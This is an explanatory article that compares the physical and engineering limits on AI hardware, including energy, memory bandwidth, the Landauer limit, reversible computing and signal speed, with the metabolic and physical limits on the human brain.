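# Hardware limits on artificial general intelligence compared with the biological limits on the brain

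## What is being compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the intellectual work people can do. It is usually measured against the human brain, which has to fit inside a skull, runs on about 20 watts, and has nerve cells that are slow compared with electronics. Computers don't have those limits, but they have others. Chips need electricity and cooling, they sit idle much of the time until data arrives, and factories can make only a limited number of them. People who think about how far AI can go disagree about which set of limits matters more.

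The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the classic argument that computer hardware has higher limits than the brain in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*; AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, a gap of seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Anything a brain does in under a second can therefore take little more than a hundred sequential steps. The skull and metabolism limit the number of neurons, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave newer figures in the company's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025). He compared the brain with a data centre on four measures: 20 watts against 200 megawatts, a few pounds of tissue against several million pounds of equipment, signals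 at 100 to 200 hertz against 10 billion, and signal speeds of 30 metres a second against the speed of light. He put the difference at "six, seven, maybe eight orders of magnitude" on all four, and concluded that human intelligence is nowhere near the upper limit.

On the other side, Dettmers (2025) argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that computation is physical and that digital hardware is already close to limits like the ones that stopped the brain from growing. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as AGI. Legg's "minimal AGI" only has to do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, while Dettmers's definition also requires robots that do economically useful physical work.

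The disagreement about hardware is real, but the same difference can count for or against machines. Legg lists the 200 megawatts as an advantage. In *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, Riaz (2026) treats the same kind of gap as a defect, because today's AI can need vast infrastructure and energy to reproduce even a small fraction of what a brain does. A large power supply could let a system do more thinking in total, but needing one is a disadvantage if the comparison is how much energy each piece of thinking takes.

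### Four resources

Any system that processes information needs computation, memory, energy and communication, and a brain has some counterpart to each.

The unit of computation for AI is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs per second. Most of these operations run on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as GPUs. The closest equivalent in a brain is a neuron adding up its incoming signals and firing when the total crosses a threshold.

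A neural network stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called parameters, which are held in memory next to the chip's arithmetic units. The brain's counterpart is the strength of its synapses, the junctions between neurons. As Riaz explains, a synapse stores and processes in the same place, whereas an ordinary chip has to move data between memory and processor for every calculation. A chip is therefore limited both by how much its memory holds and by its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second the memory can deliver.

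An artificial system runs on electricity and the brain on food. The artificial system sends signals through wires and optical fibre, while the brain sends them along axons, the long fibres of nerve cells. The speed of axons also limits the brain's size. Bostrom calculates how big a system can be if any two parts must exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds. At 120 metres a second, the top speed for axons, the limit is about 0.11 cubic metres. At Legg's figure of 30 metres a second, it is a sphere 15 centimetres across, or about 1.8 litres, which is not much more than a human brain. An electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet within the same time limit.

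The table compares raw figures for the brain, a chip and a data centre. The neuron count comes from Riaz and the synapse count from Sandberg's *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016). The chip is NVIDIA's Rubin GPU. Its figures come from NVIDIA's product page, except for power, which is an assumption in NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet for one configuration. The data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest of those that the research organisation Epoch AI tracks through satellite images and permits. Epoch gives its size as 1.475 million "H100 equivalents", a unit based on an older NVIDIA chip. The table converts these at the rate in Epoch's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, a page on a rival site in Indiana.

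| | Human brain | One accelerator (Rubin GPU) | One data centre (Colossus 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 86 billion neurons, each firing at most about 200 times a second; no agreed figure in FLOP/s | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8-bit precision | about 2.9 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second |
| Memory | roughly 10¹⁵ synapses; about 10⁹ bits of stored information on one estimate | 288 GB, with a bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s | no published total; NVIDIA specifies 12 million GB for a 100 MW site of 40,000 Rubin GPUs |
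| Power | about 20 W | 1,800 W | 1,246 MW for the computing hardware |
| Communication | 30 to 120 metres a second along axons | 3 TB/s to other chips in its rack, 0.45 TB/s beyond it | signals at up to 300,000 km a second |

Dividing one column by another mostly doesn't give a meaningful ratio. The accelerator holds about 2,300 times the billion bits that Bostrom quotes for an adult's stored knowledge, but if each synapse counts as one byte, a single brain would fill about 3,500 accelerators. Ratios for computation are even less reliable, because estimates of the brain's equivalent FLOP/s differ by many orders of magnitude.

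Power can be compared directly, in watts. At 20 watts per brain, the Colossus 2 data centre has the power capacity of about 62 million brains. But neither figure includes supporting systems. The body that feeds and cools the brain needs perhaps 80 watts more, and cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% to the data-centre figure, according to Epoch.

A data centre runs many jobs and many copies of a model at once, so it may be fairer to compare it with a large population of people, who have to share their thoughts through speech and writing, than with one mind. The 99 AI data centres on Epoch's list have a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts, still less than the 160 gigawatts or so that the brains of 8 billion people draw.

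### When a limit binds

A large advantage in one resource may not help if another resource limits the speed. Suppose a single Rubin GPU, with the specifications in the table, runs a hypothetical language model with 200 billion parameters of one byte each. To generate each token (a word or piece of a word), the chip has to read all 200 GB of parameters and do about two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition.

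- Reading: 200 GB ÷ 19.2 TB/s = 10.4 milliseconds
- Arithmetic: 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP ÷ 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 0.023 milliseconds

The chip generates about 96 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. That rate would nearly double with twice the memory bandwidth but would not change with twice the FLOP/s. Memory bandwidth is the binding constraint here, which means that it currently limits output and that relaxing any other limit would change nothing.

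Now let the chip handle many conversations together, in what engineers call a batch. One reading of the parameters serves all of them, so total output climbs with every conversation added. At around 450 conversations the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, and from there on arithmetic binds. Except that the chip never gets that far. Each conversation needs memory for its own text so far, say 1 GB, and the parameters leave only 88 GB free. With 88 conversations the memory is full, and capacity has become the binding constraint. Triple the memory and arithmetic binds after all. (A fuller sum would add the time for reading each conversation's own data, which brings bandwidth back in.)

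Brains are subject to the same logic. A roomier skull does nothing for an animal that cannot feed more neurons.

This weakens the speed comparison somewhat. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire about a hundred times a second. Even if it takes a thousand transistor operations to do one neuron's work, the machine would be at least ten thousand times faster on those figures. The chip in the example above also switches billions of times a second, but it writes only 96 tokens in that time because it is waiting for memory. Legg's 10 billion hertz therefore doesn't tell us how fast a machine can finish a thought. The token rate doesn't show that the chip is slow either, since producing a token takes much more work than one firing of one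 neuron.

### Three meanings of "bind more tightly"

The question of whether hardware or biology "binds more tightly" could be about how much room for improvement remains, cost, or how easily a limit can be overcome.

Headroom is the factor by which a quantity could still improve before it reaches a stated limit. For signal speed, the limit is the speed of light, which is about 2.5 million times faster than signals in the fastest axons. Signals in a data centre already travel at a good fraction of light speed, so they have almost no headroom. By this measure the machine is more tightly limited than the brain, because its signals are already so much faster. Little headroom suggests limited future progress but doesn't imply poor present performance.

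The brain and computer hardware can be compared by the resources each needs to do the same work. The table gives power, which isn't enough to compare energy use, because energy is power multiplied by time. A brain uses 72,000 joules in an hour. An accelerator at 1,800 watts uses that much in 40 seconds, so on a task that takes a person an hour, it uses less energy only if it finishes in under 40 seconds. Which system uses less energy depends heavily on how each does the task. Sandberg calls it a mistake to assume that people and machines need equal energy for the same cognitive task. His example is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. The brain may well use less energy for seeing, walking and many other abilities that evolution has refined.

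The remaining meaning is how hard or slow a limit is to relax. Nobody can raise a brain's power budget from 20 watts to 40, but data centres can add power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana site, which the AI company Anthropic uses, grew from 398 megawatts in June 2025 to 1,037 in October 2026. Another data centre, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's page *Colossus 2*, and 1,246 by the end of November. Epoch also found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But the Indiana site has cost about $39 billion so far, and Epoch does not expect its next stage before March 2028.

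So the answers can differ for the same resource. A brain may do a task on a hundredth of the energy and still be the more tightly limited system, because a data centre's owner can buy another hundred megawatts, whereas nobody can buy more power for a brain. How easily a limit can be relaxed probably matters most for whether AI can overtake people within some years. Cost determines whether using the result is worthwhile, and headroom matters for how far progress could eventually go. Extra power helps a machine only where power or computation is the limiting factor. People can get around the limits of a fixed brain by adding more people and dividing the work.

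### Training, running and the kinds of evidence

Training an AI model and running it place different demands on hardware. During training, computers repeatedly feed the network examples, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust its parameters to reduce that error. The standard training job in NVIDIA's datasheet is a model with 10 trillion parameters that learns from 100 trillion tokens in a month. When the model is run afterwards, the parameters stay fixed, and each new input passes through them to produce an output. Developers can run as many copies as they have chips for.

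Training models and running them for users often compete for the same machines. Semafor reported that most chips in the Amazon project that includes the Indiana site run models for users. It also reported that Anthropic trains on some of those chips in the evening and pauses training when daytime demand returns.

A brain learns while it works rather than in a separate training phase, and nobody can copy the result. Legg says trained models become "relatively static objects", although he adds that developers are bringing in more learning. Anyone comparing their energy use therefore has to state whether training is included. A brain running at 20 watts for twenty years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours, which Colossus 2 at full capacity would use in ten seconds. A month of training uses far more energy than the brain does, but the gap narrows when that energy is divided among all the copies of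 the trained model.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the comparison, and each has limits. Physical theory gives upper bounds that apply to both brains and chips, but it doesn't show whether engineers can get near them. Measurements of brains show what stops living tissue from growing or speeding up, but not what intelligence requires in general. According to Sandberg, the brain's energy use proves that a system that efficient can exist, but other systems might do the same work with far less energy or far more. He says that assigning the brain a number of operations and then calculating the energy required "will give you any answer you want". Such estimates are still useful for ruling out extremes.

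Figures for chips are precise, but they are mostly peaks. NVIDIA's headline figure for Rubin is 50 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, nearly three times the one in the table, but it applies to 4-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip many of them. The June datasheet also listed 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, while the later product page lists 19.2 TB/s. The uncertainty is larger for whole data centres. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Those estimates are for capacity, and sites typically use 60 to 80% of it.

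The cost of AI systems in actual use is the closest measure of what people care about, which is the price of finished work. But that cost reflects the software as much as the hardware, and it is known only for tasks that somebody has measured. Industry data show how fast builders have been relaxing the limits on machines, and growth models use those data to make predictions by assuming whether the pace will last. Old forecasts help check such assumptions. If a predicted limit never appeared, the forecaster's reasoning or timing was wrong, but there could still be a limit further on.

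## Limits set by physics

Thermodynamics and the speed of light limit every computer, whether its parts are transistors or cells. Today's chips are millions of times less efficient than the best-known of these limits allows, but engineering problems will probably stop ordinary chips from improving long before they reach it.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer has to give off heat whenever it erases information. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, set out the reasoning for a memory that holds a single bit:

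1. Before erasure, the memory is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1. Its entropy, a measure of how many states are open to it, is k ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693.
2. Erasure resets the memory to 0 whatever it held before. Only one state remains, so the entropy is now zero.
3. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy cannot fall on average. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2.
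4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy by absorbing heat, and a gain of k ln 2 takes kT ln 2 of heat.

Erasing one bit of information releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature (300 kelvin), a minimum called the Landauer limit. The limit also applies to any computing step whose input can't be worked out from its output, because such a step loses information. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs.

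Bérut's group first tested Landauer's principle directly in 2012, using a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across, suspended in water. A laser held the bead in one of two neighbouring traps, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier between the traps, pushed the bead towards the 0 side and raised the barrier again. The more slowly they did this, the closer the heat released came to the principle's minimum, kT ln 2.

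Their erasures sometimes failed, so they had to correct the result. In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) achieved complete erasure and measured an energy use of 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, against the predicted 0.69 kT. They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier without pushing the bead, so it could end up on either side. That used only 0.05 kT. So the heat comes from losing the information and not from moving the barrier, which is important for reversible computing. In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, Hong (2014) repeated the test with tiny magnets.

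All these experiments were slow. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, stored a bit in the position of a tiny vibrating lever. Slow erasure takes work within 1% of the limit, but the excess is inversely proportional to the erasure time. By their fit, an erasure lasting ten vibrations, or 9 milliseconds, takes 1.1 kT of work, about 60% above the minimum. A modern processor completes about 17 million clock cycles in that time. Smaller devices can settle faster, so the delay isn't universal. The experimenters also count only the work done on the bead or lever. The lasers, cameras and computers around it use far more energy, so the results confirm that the minimum exists but don't show how to build a computer that runs near it.

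### From bits to operations

Chip makers count FLOP, not erased bits, so comparing a chip with the Landauer limit requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes ten for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. Each operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, which erases eight bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. At room temperature, the Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, so the ceiling is about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.

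NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has a peak of 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. At 1,800 watts, that is 9.7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, which is below the physical limit by a factor of about 3 million (6.5 orders of magnitude). The table gives the same comparison for the other number formats on NVIDIA's product page, with the number of erased bits scaled to the precision.

| Number format | Erased bits per operation (assumed) | Landauer ceiling, FLOP per joule | Rubin's peak, FLOP per joule | Gap |
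|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 20 | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 2.2 × 10¹² | 7 million |
| 8-bit | 10 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 9.7 × 10¹² | 3 million |
| 4-bit | 5 | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 3 million |

Comparing Rubin's headline 4-bit figure with the 8-bit ceiling mixes formats and understates the gap, giving a factor of only about a million. The power rating is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives 2,300 watts, which would widen every gap in the table by more than a quarter.

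These are also peak figures, and real jobs fall short of them. In the earlier example of a Rubin GPU serving one conversation, the chip did about 4 × 10¹³ useful FLOP/s while it waited for memory. If it drew full power throughout, the gap to the ceiling would be over a billion. (It would draw somewhat less while waiting.)

Ten erased bits is an optimistic assumption for future machines. It covers little more than the difference in size between the multiplication's inputs and its output, whereas an ordinary circuit also erases intermediate results at many gates. A design that erased only ten bits would have to do much of its internal work reversibly.

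### Why practical limits come sooner

A bit stays where it is because an energy barrier holds it there, and random thermal motion can carry it over. The chance of that falls as e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. If the barrier is only kT ln 2 high, the chance is one half and the memory is useless. Now take a chip with 80 billion transistors and 1.83 billion clock cycles a second, like NVIDIA's older H100, and suppose a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle. To keep such a chip to one error a month, the barrier has to be about 59 kT, which is 85 times the Landauer limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, likewise put the price of reliability at one to two orders of magnitude. (CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips.)

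A high barrier doesn't have to waste energy. Jun's group used one of 13 kT and got nearly all the energy back by moving it slowly. Ordinary chips don't do this. Their working memory, DRAM, stores a 1 as charge on a capacitor and erases it by draining the charge. Chen and Limmer (2026), in *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory*, calculate that this abrupt method loses a quarter of CV² on average, where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. In their model, the loss is about 32 times the Landauer limit at 0.08 volts. It rises with the square of the voltage, and real chips run at closer to 1 volt. Slower and better-timed voltage changes would lose less. But in SRAM, the other main kind of memory, going too slowly also wastes energy, because the circuit draws power just to hold its bit.

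Erasing bits slowly may not bring DRAM down to the Landauer limit either. At the Japanese telecoms company NTT, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, built a silicon memory cell in which they could count single electrons, and erased it about 2,000 times. The cell stayed above the limit even when they allowed effectively unlimited time, and erasure became less efficient as they made it more reliable. Unlike the bead, which had two valleys to rest in, one for each state, a capacitor has only one. A stored bit is therefore always out of balance, and charge rushes out and produces heat as soon as the cell opens, whatever the cell's voltage settings. Shimizu and colleagues think the constraint applies widely because most electronic circuits are made of transistors and capacitors.

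Wires use even more energy. Sending a signal requires charging a wire, and longer wires take more energy to charge. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules) and reading a bit from DRAM takes about 5 picojoules (5 × 10⁻¹² joules). Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as using it, and reading each bit takes about 1.7 billion times the Landauer limit. Shrinking transistors hardly reduces this energy, because a centimetre of wire on a chip has had about the same capacitance since at least 2007. Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that wires in brains and chips share a minimum energy per nanometre.

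Machines can't easily be both fast and densely packed, because their heat has to escape through their surface. An H100 gives off 700 watts of heat from 814 square millimetres of silicon, about 860 times the power of full sunlight on the same area. Stacking ten such layers would shorten the wires, but the stack would have to shed ten times the heat through much the same surface. Doubling every dimension of a solid block of circuitry gives it eight times the heat but only four times the surface. Designers therefore keep hot chips thin and flat, which makes the wires to memory longer. Cannell calculates that if a brain-like circuit of about 10 watts ran a million times faster at the same energy per step, it would give off 10 megawatts and its surface would be much hotter than the sun's.

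Cooling a computer can't bring the total energy needed to erase a bit below the room-temperature limit, even though kT ln 2 shrinks as T falls. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports a superconducting memory bit that runs at an estimated five times the physical minimum, at −269°C. The minimum at that temperature is about 72 times lower than at room temperature. But a refrigerator has to pump the heat out into a warm room, and even a perfect one gives off 72 joules there for every joule it removes from the cold part. This exactly cancels the gain, and real refrigerators do worse. Cold circuits can still use less energy overall than today's chips, which are far above the limit.

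### How much room ordinary chips have left

Ho and colleagues, writing for Epoch AI, tried to estimate where these problems will stop ordinary chips. Their model adds two costs for each 4-bit operation:

- Transistors: energy per switch × number of switches
- Wires: capacitance per unit length × average wire length × number of wires × voltage²

They give each quantity a range from today's chips, industry roadmaps and theoretical minimums.

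| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Transistor switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Capacitance of wire | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

When every quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so improving only one of them could at most halve the total. Ho and colleagues then run the model on thousands of random combinations of values. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule at 4-bit precision. They divide this by 16 to get a 16-bit figure, since the work of multiplying grows with the square of the number of digits. The result is 207 times the H100's peak of 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule at that precision. They interpret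 this as a 50% chance that improvement stops before about 200-fold, and their summary gives a range of 50- to 1,000-fold.

Rubin has used up some of that room, but how much depends on the number format. Its 16-bit peak is about 130 times below the ceiling, and its 4-bit peak is about 240 times below. The 4-bit gap is larger because going from 16 bits to 4 raises the ceiling 16-fold but raises a real chip's peak less than ninefold. Even a 130-fold gap leaves a lot of room, though it is tens of thousands of times smaller than the gap to the Landauer limit.

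The ranges are wide because several inputs are educated guesses. In a 2023 talk, Sandia National Laboratories gave a less hopeful estimate, that conventional CMOS is only about a factor of ten from its final limit. The estimates may differ partly because Sandia's figure covers the low-level energy of the devices, while Ho and colleagues also allow for circuits that need fewer switches per operation. By their figures, an H100 uses about ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier would need.

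Recent progress has been slow compared with the remaining room for improvement. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* found that efficiency was doubling every two years. At that pace, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years. But Rubin's peak 16-bit performance per watt is only about 1.6 times the H100's, a gain that would have taken less than a year and a half at the earlier pace. NVIDIA has focused more on lower precision. In June 2026, IBM announced a manufacturing process it calls sub-1-nanometre, a name that refers to a generation of technology rather than the size of the chip's parts. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that the process is up to 70% more energy-efficient than IBM's 2021 technology and could reach the market within five years. A 200-fold gain would require ten improvements of that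 size.

### Reversible computing

Ho and colleagues leave out analog chips, chips that compute inside their memory, and any design that avoids erasing bits. The last of these, reversible computing, is the only known way past the Landauer limit. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards. For instance, a reversible version of the AND gate passes both inputs through unchanged and flips a third bit only if both inputs are 1. The circuit computes a result, copies it out, and then runs the steps in reverse, which returns its scratch memory to the starting state without erasing anything. It must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy only for each bit that is eventually erased.

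Laboratory experiments support Landauer's principle. In Jun's control experiment, the energy required fell nearly to zero when nothing was erased, and Michael Frank's review *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a similar result with electric charge moving through a resistor.

Reversible computing is attractive for chips mainly because it could recover the energy stored in each charged wire and transistor, which is far larger than the Landauer limit. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a software tool for designing reversible circuits, explains that a circuit can recover its charge only if the charge has a path to flow back along, and that this path exists only if the circuit undoes its computation. An ordinary gate that discards a bit therefore loses the whole switching energy, thousands of times kT or more, rather than just kT ln 2.

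Recovering the charge takes time because the voltage has to rise and fall gradually. *RENESIS* puts the tradeoff between speed and energy at roughly one for one. The circuit also needs extra lines to carry the information it must not discard, and *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) predicts that a converted chip will take up more area.

Quanta Magazine (2025) reports the case for using reversible chips in AI, where many processors can share the work. If each chip runs at half speed and there are twice as many, total output stays the same, but each operation takes half the energy, so the whole system draws half the power. However, Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and the cost of its electricity over five years at about $3,000. At those prices, a second chip would cost $30,000 and save $1,500 in electricity. Slow reversible chips make sense only if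 they become very cheap, or if a data centre can't get more power at any price.

Prototype reversible chips have so far saved much less energy than theory allows. Vaire Computing, a start-up founded in London in 2021, has made a test chip with circuits that recycle charge. *Startup working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI* (Kahn, May 2025) reported a 50% energy saving in the company's initial tests. That chip held only simple logic, such as adders. *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit*, in eeNews Europe, quotes Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley describing this logic as "relatively simple and unoptimized". *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, in Science News, reported that in an August test the chip used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. A 30% saving gives 1.4 times as much computing per joule, which is less than IBM expects from its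 next generation of ordinary transistors.

The science publication FirstPrinciples cites Vaire Computing's plan for a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, and theoretical estimates of up to 4,000-fold gains from reversible computing. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept. The principle is sound, but nobody has yet shown a net benefit in a processor that could run an AI model.

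### Signal speed and size

Light travels through an optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two million times as fast as a signal in a nerve fibre that conducts at 100 metres a second. A machine can therefore be far larger than a brain and still send a signal from one side to the other in the same time, as Bostrom calculated.

But the machine loses that advantage if it also uses its speed. The largest distance a signal can cover in one step is its speed divided by the number of steps per second:

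- Brain, 1,000 steps a second: 100 m/s ÷ 1,000 = 10 centimetres
- Machine, 1,000 steps a second: 200,000 km/s ÷ 1,000 = 200 kilometres
- Machine, 2 billion steps a second: 200,000 km/s ÷ 2 billion = 10 centimetres

Cannell points out that, by coincidence, the fastest signals in both brains and computers travel about 10 centimetres per step. A signal takes 5 microseconds to cross a data centre a kilometre wide, or about 9,000 clock cycles at the H100's rate. A brain with the same delay, measured in steps, would take nine seconds to send a signal from one side to the other.

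How much this matters depends on how often distant parts have to exchange results, which is usually much less than once per clock cycle. The language model in the earlier example takes 10.4 milliseconds per token. Suppose each token passes through 100 layers in turn, and the chips have to exchange results after every layer. Each layer then takes about 0.1 milliseconds, in which time light in fibre travels 20 kilometres. At a thousand times the speed, the distance falls to 20 metres, even before allowing for switching delays and the time the arithmetic takes. A machine can be much bigger than a brain or much faster, and to some extent both, but every gain in speed reduces the size at which it can still work as a single mind. This limit doesn't apply to separate copies that only exchange finished work.

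### Energy ceilings and the cost of intelligence

The energy limits allow machines far beyond today's. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a chip running on the brain's 20 watts would do more 16-bit arithmetic than a Rubin GPU does on 1,800 watts. At the Landauer limit, with ten bit erasures per operation, 20 watts would provide about a fifth of the peak 8-bit computing power of the Colossus 2 data centre. Energy supply is no tighter a limit in principle. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, a year of the world's energy use would power about 10³⁵ operations on the best possible ordinary chips, ten billion times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

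These limits don't determine how much energy intelligence requires, because physics sets a minimum energy per operation but not the number of operations a task needs. Someone looking for a name in an alphabetical list of a billion can read it from the top, which may take a billion comparisons, or keep halving the list, which takes 30. The Landauer limit for each comparison is the same either way. Human thought may already use close to the fewest operations possible for what it does, or a better method might need only a millionth as many. Researchers have to study the brain to find out what 20 watts can achieve in practice.

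## Limits measured in brains

The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. Biologists have found several reasons why brains don't grow larger or work faster. Some come from neurons themselves, such as the energy each signal takes and the speed at which it travels. Others exist only because the brain is part of an animal, which has to pass through a birth canal, find food and carry its own head. A data centre doesn't have to do these things, so only the limits on neurons could apply to machines, and only where chips face the same physical problem.

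### Where the 20 watts go

A neuron signals by letting charged atoms, mostly sodium ions, flow in through its membrane. It then has to pump them out, which takes one molecule of ATP (the fuel of cells) for every three sodium ions. Researchers can therefore estimate the energy that signalling uses by counting the ions that each kind of signal lets in, multiplying by the number of signals and converting the total to ATP. In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) did this for rodent grey matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies of neurons and most of their synapses. They estimated that 47% of the energy for signalling goes on spikes, the pulses that neurons send down their axons. Another 34% goes on the currents that arriving signals set off in the next cell, and 13% on keeping neurons at their resting voltage.

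Attwell and Laughlin's figure for the energy used by spikes was too high. They had calculated the minimum sodium needed to produce a spike and multiplied it by four, because much of the sodium entering the squid giant axon is wasted. Later recordings from mammalian cortex gave a factor of only 1.24. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, put the new factor into the old budget. The share for spikes fell to 21%, the share for the receiving side of synapses rose to 50%, and the estimated total for signalling fell by about a third. Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design of the cerebral cortex*, attributes the revision instead to the early budgets' assumption that synapses release transmitter less often than they do. He also concludes that synapses use the most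 energy.

These budgets are still rough. Howarth and colleagues estimate 27 micromoles of ATP per gram of tissue per minute, after adding a quarter for housekeeping such as replacing worn-out proteins, but measurements in rats range from 33 to 50. The split also differs between regions. In the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, maintaining the resting voltage uses 54% of the signalling energy, because huge numbers of tiny neurons there have very long axons.

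In *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* (2021), Levy and Calvert divided the energy use of the human cortex another way, into computation and communication. They estimated that computation uses 0.1 watts and long-distance communication 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much. Only part of the brain's fuel is available for either. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) cites figures from their audit showing that the brain receives 17 watts as glucose, loses 8.9 as heat and gets 6.2 as usable ATP.

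That ratio depends heavily on how the energy is counted. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), an earlier version of the same work, gave 0.2 watts for computation and a ratio of just over 20 to 1. The 35 to 1 ratio is also hard to reconcile with the energy budget for rats, where half of the signalling energy goes to receiving synapses. Neurons add up their inputs there, and if all of that energy is counted as computation, computation uses more energy than spikes and the release and recycling of transmitter combined. So 35 to 1 is one defensible estimate, but it is safer to conclude that moving signals around takes a large part of the brain's energy.

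Chips have the same problem, since fetching a number from memory takes far more energy than calculating with it. Of the limits in this section, the energy needed for communication is the most likely to apply to both brains and machines.

The brain's energy supply also limits how often neurons fire. Bostrom's figure of 200 spikes a second is a peak that few neurons sustain. Sandberg quotes a 2003 estimate that an average above 3.1 spikes a second would take more energy than the brain normally uses, so no more than about 1% of neurons can fire at the same time. That estimate predates the discovery that spikes use little energy, so the true limit on the average is probably somewhat higher, though still far below 200.

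Heat is a related limit. Sandberg calls the cooling of a 20-watt brain relatively tight, since the blood that cools it arrives at body temperature. He puts the blood flow at 750 to 1,000 millilitres a minute. If that blood carried away all 20 watts, it would leave about 0.3 to 0.4 degrees Celsius warmer than it arrived. A brain that used twice the power would need twice the blood flow or would run warmer.

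### Calories and the number of neurons

Large brains use a lot of energy because they have many neurons. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel (2011) found that a brain's energy use rises in direct proportion to its number of neurons. The human brain uses 20 watts for 86 billion neurons, or about 5 kilocalories a day per billion. Its number of neurons is therefore enough to explain why it uses 20% of the body's energy. It has about ten times as many neurons as a rodent brain of the same size would have.

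*Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* (Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel, 2012) uses this result to explain why gorillas, which are bigger than people, have much smaller brains. A larger primate needs more food but also gathers more in an hour. In the paper's model, hourly intake rises with body mass to the power 0.526, while the body's energy needs, by the usual rule, rise with mass to the power 0.75. Doubling body mass therefore multiplies energy needs by 1.68 but hourly intake by only 1.44, so the animal has to feed for about 17% longer each day. Every extra billion neurons adds to the feeding time, and an ape eating raw food doesn't have enough hours in the day to support both a very large body and a very large number of neurons. On this account, early humans overcame the limit by learning to cook, which gets more energy out of the same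 food.

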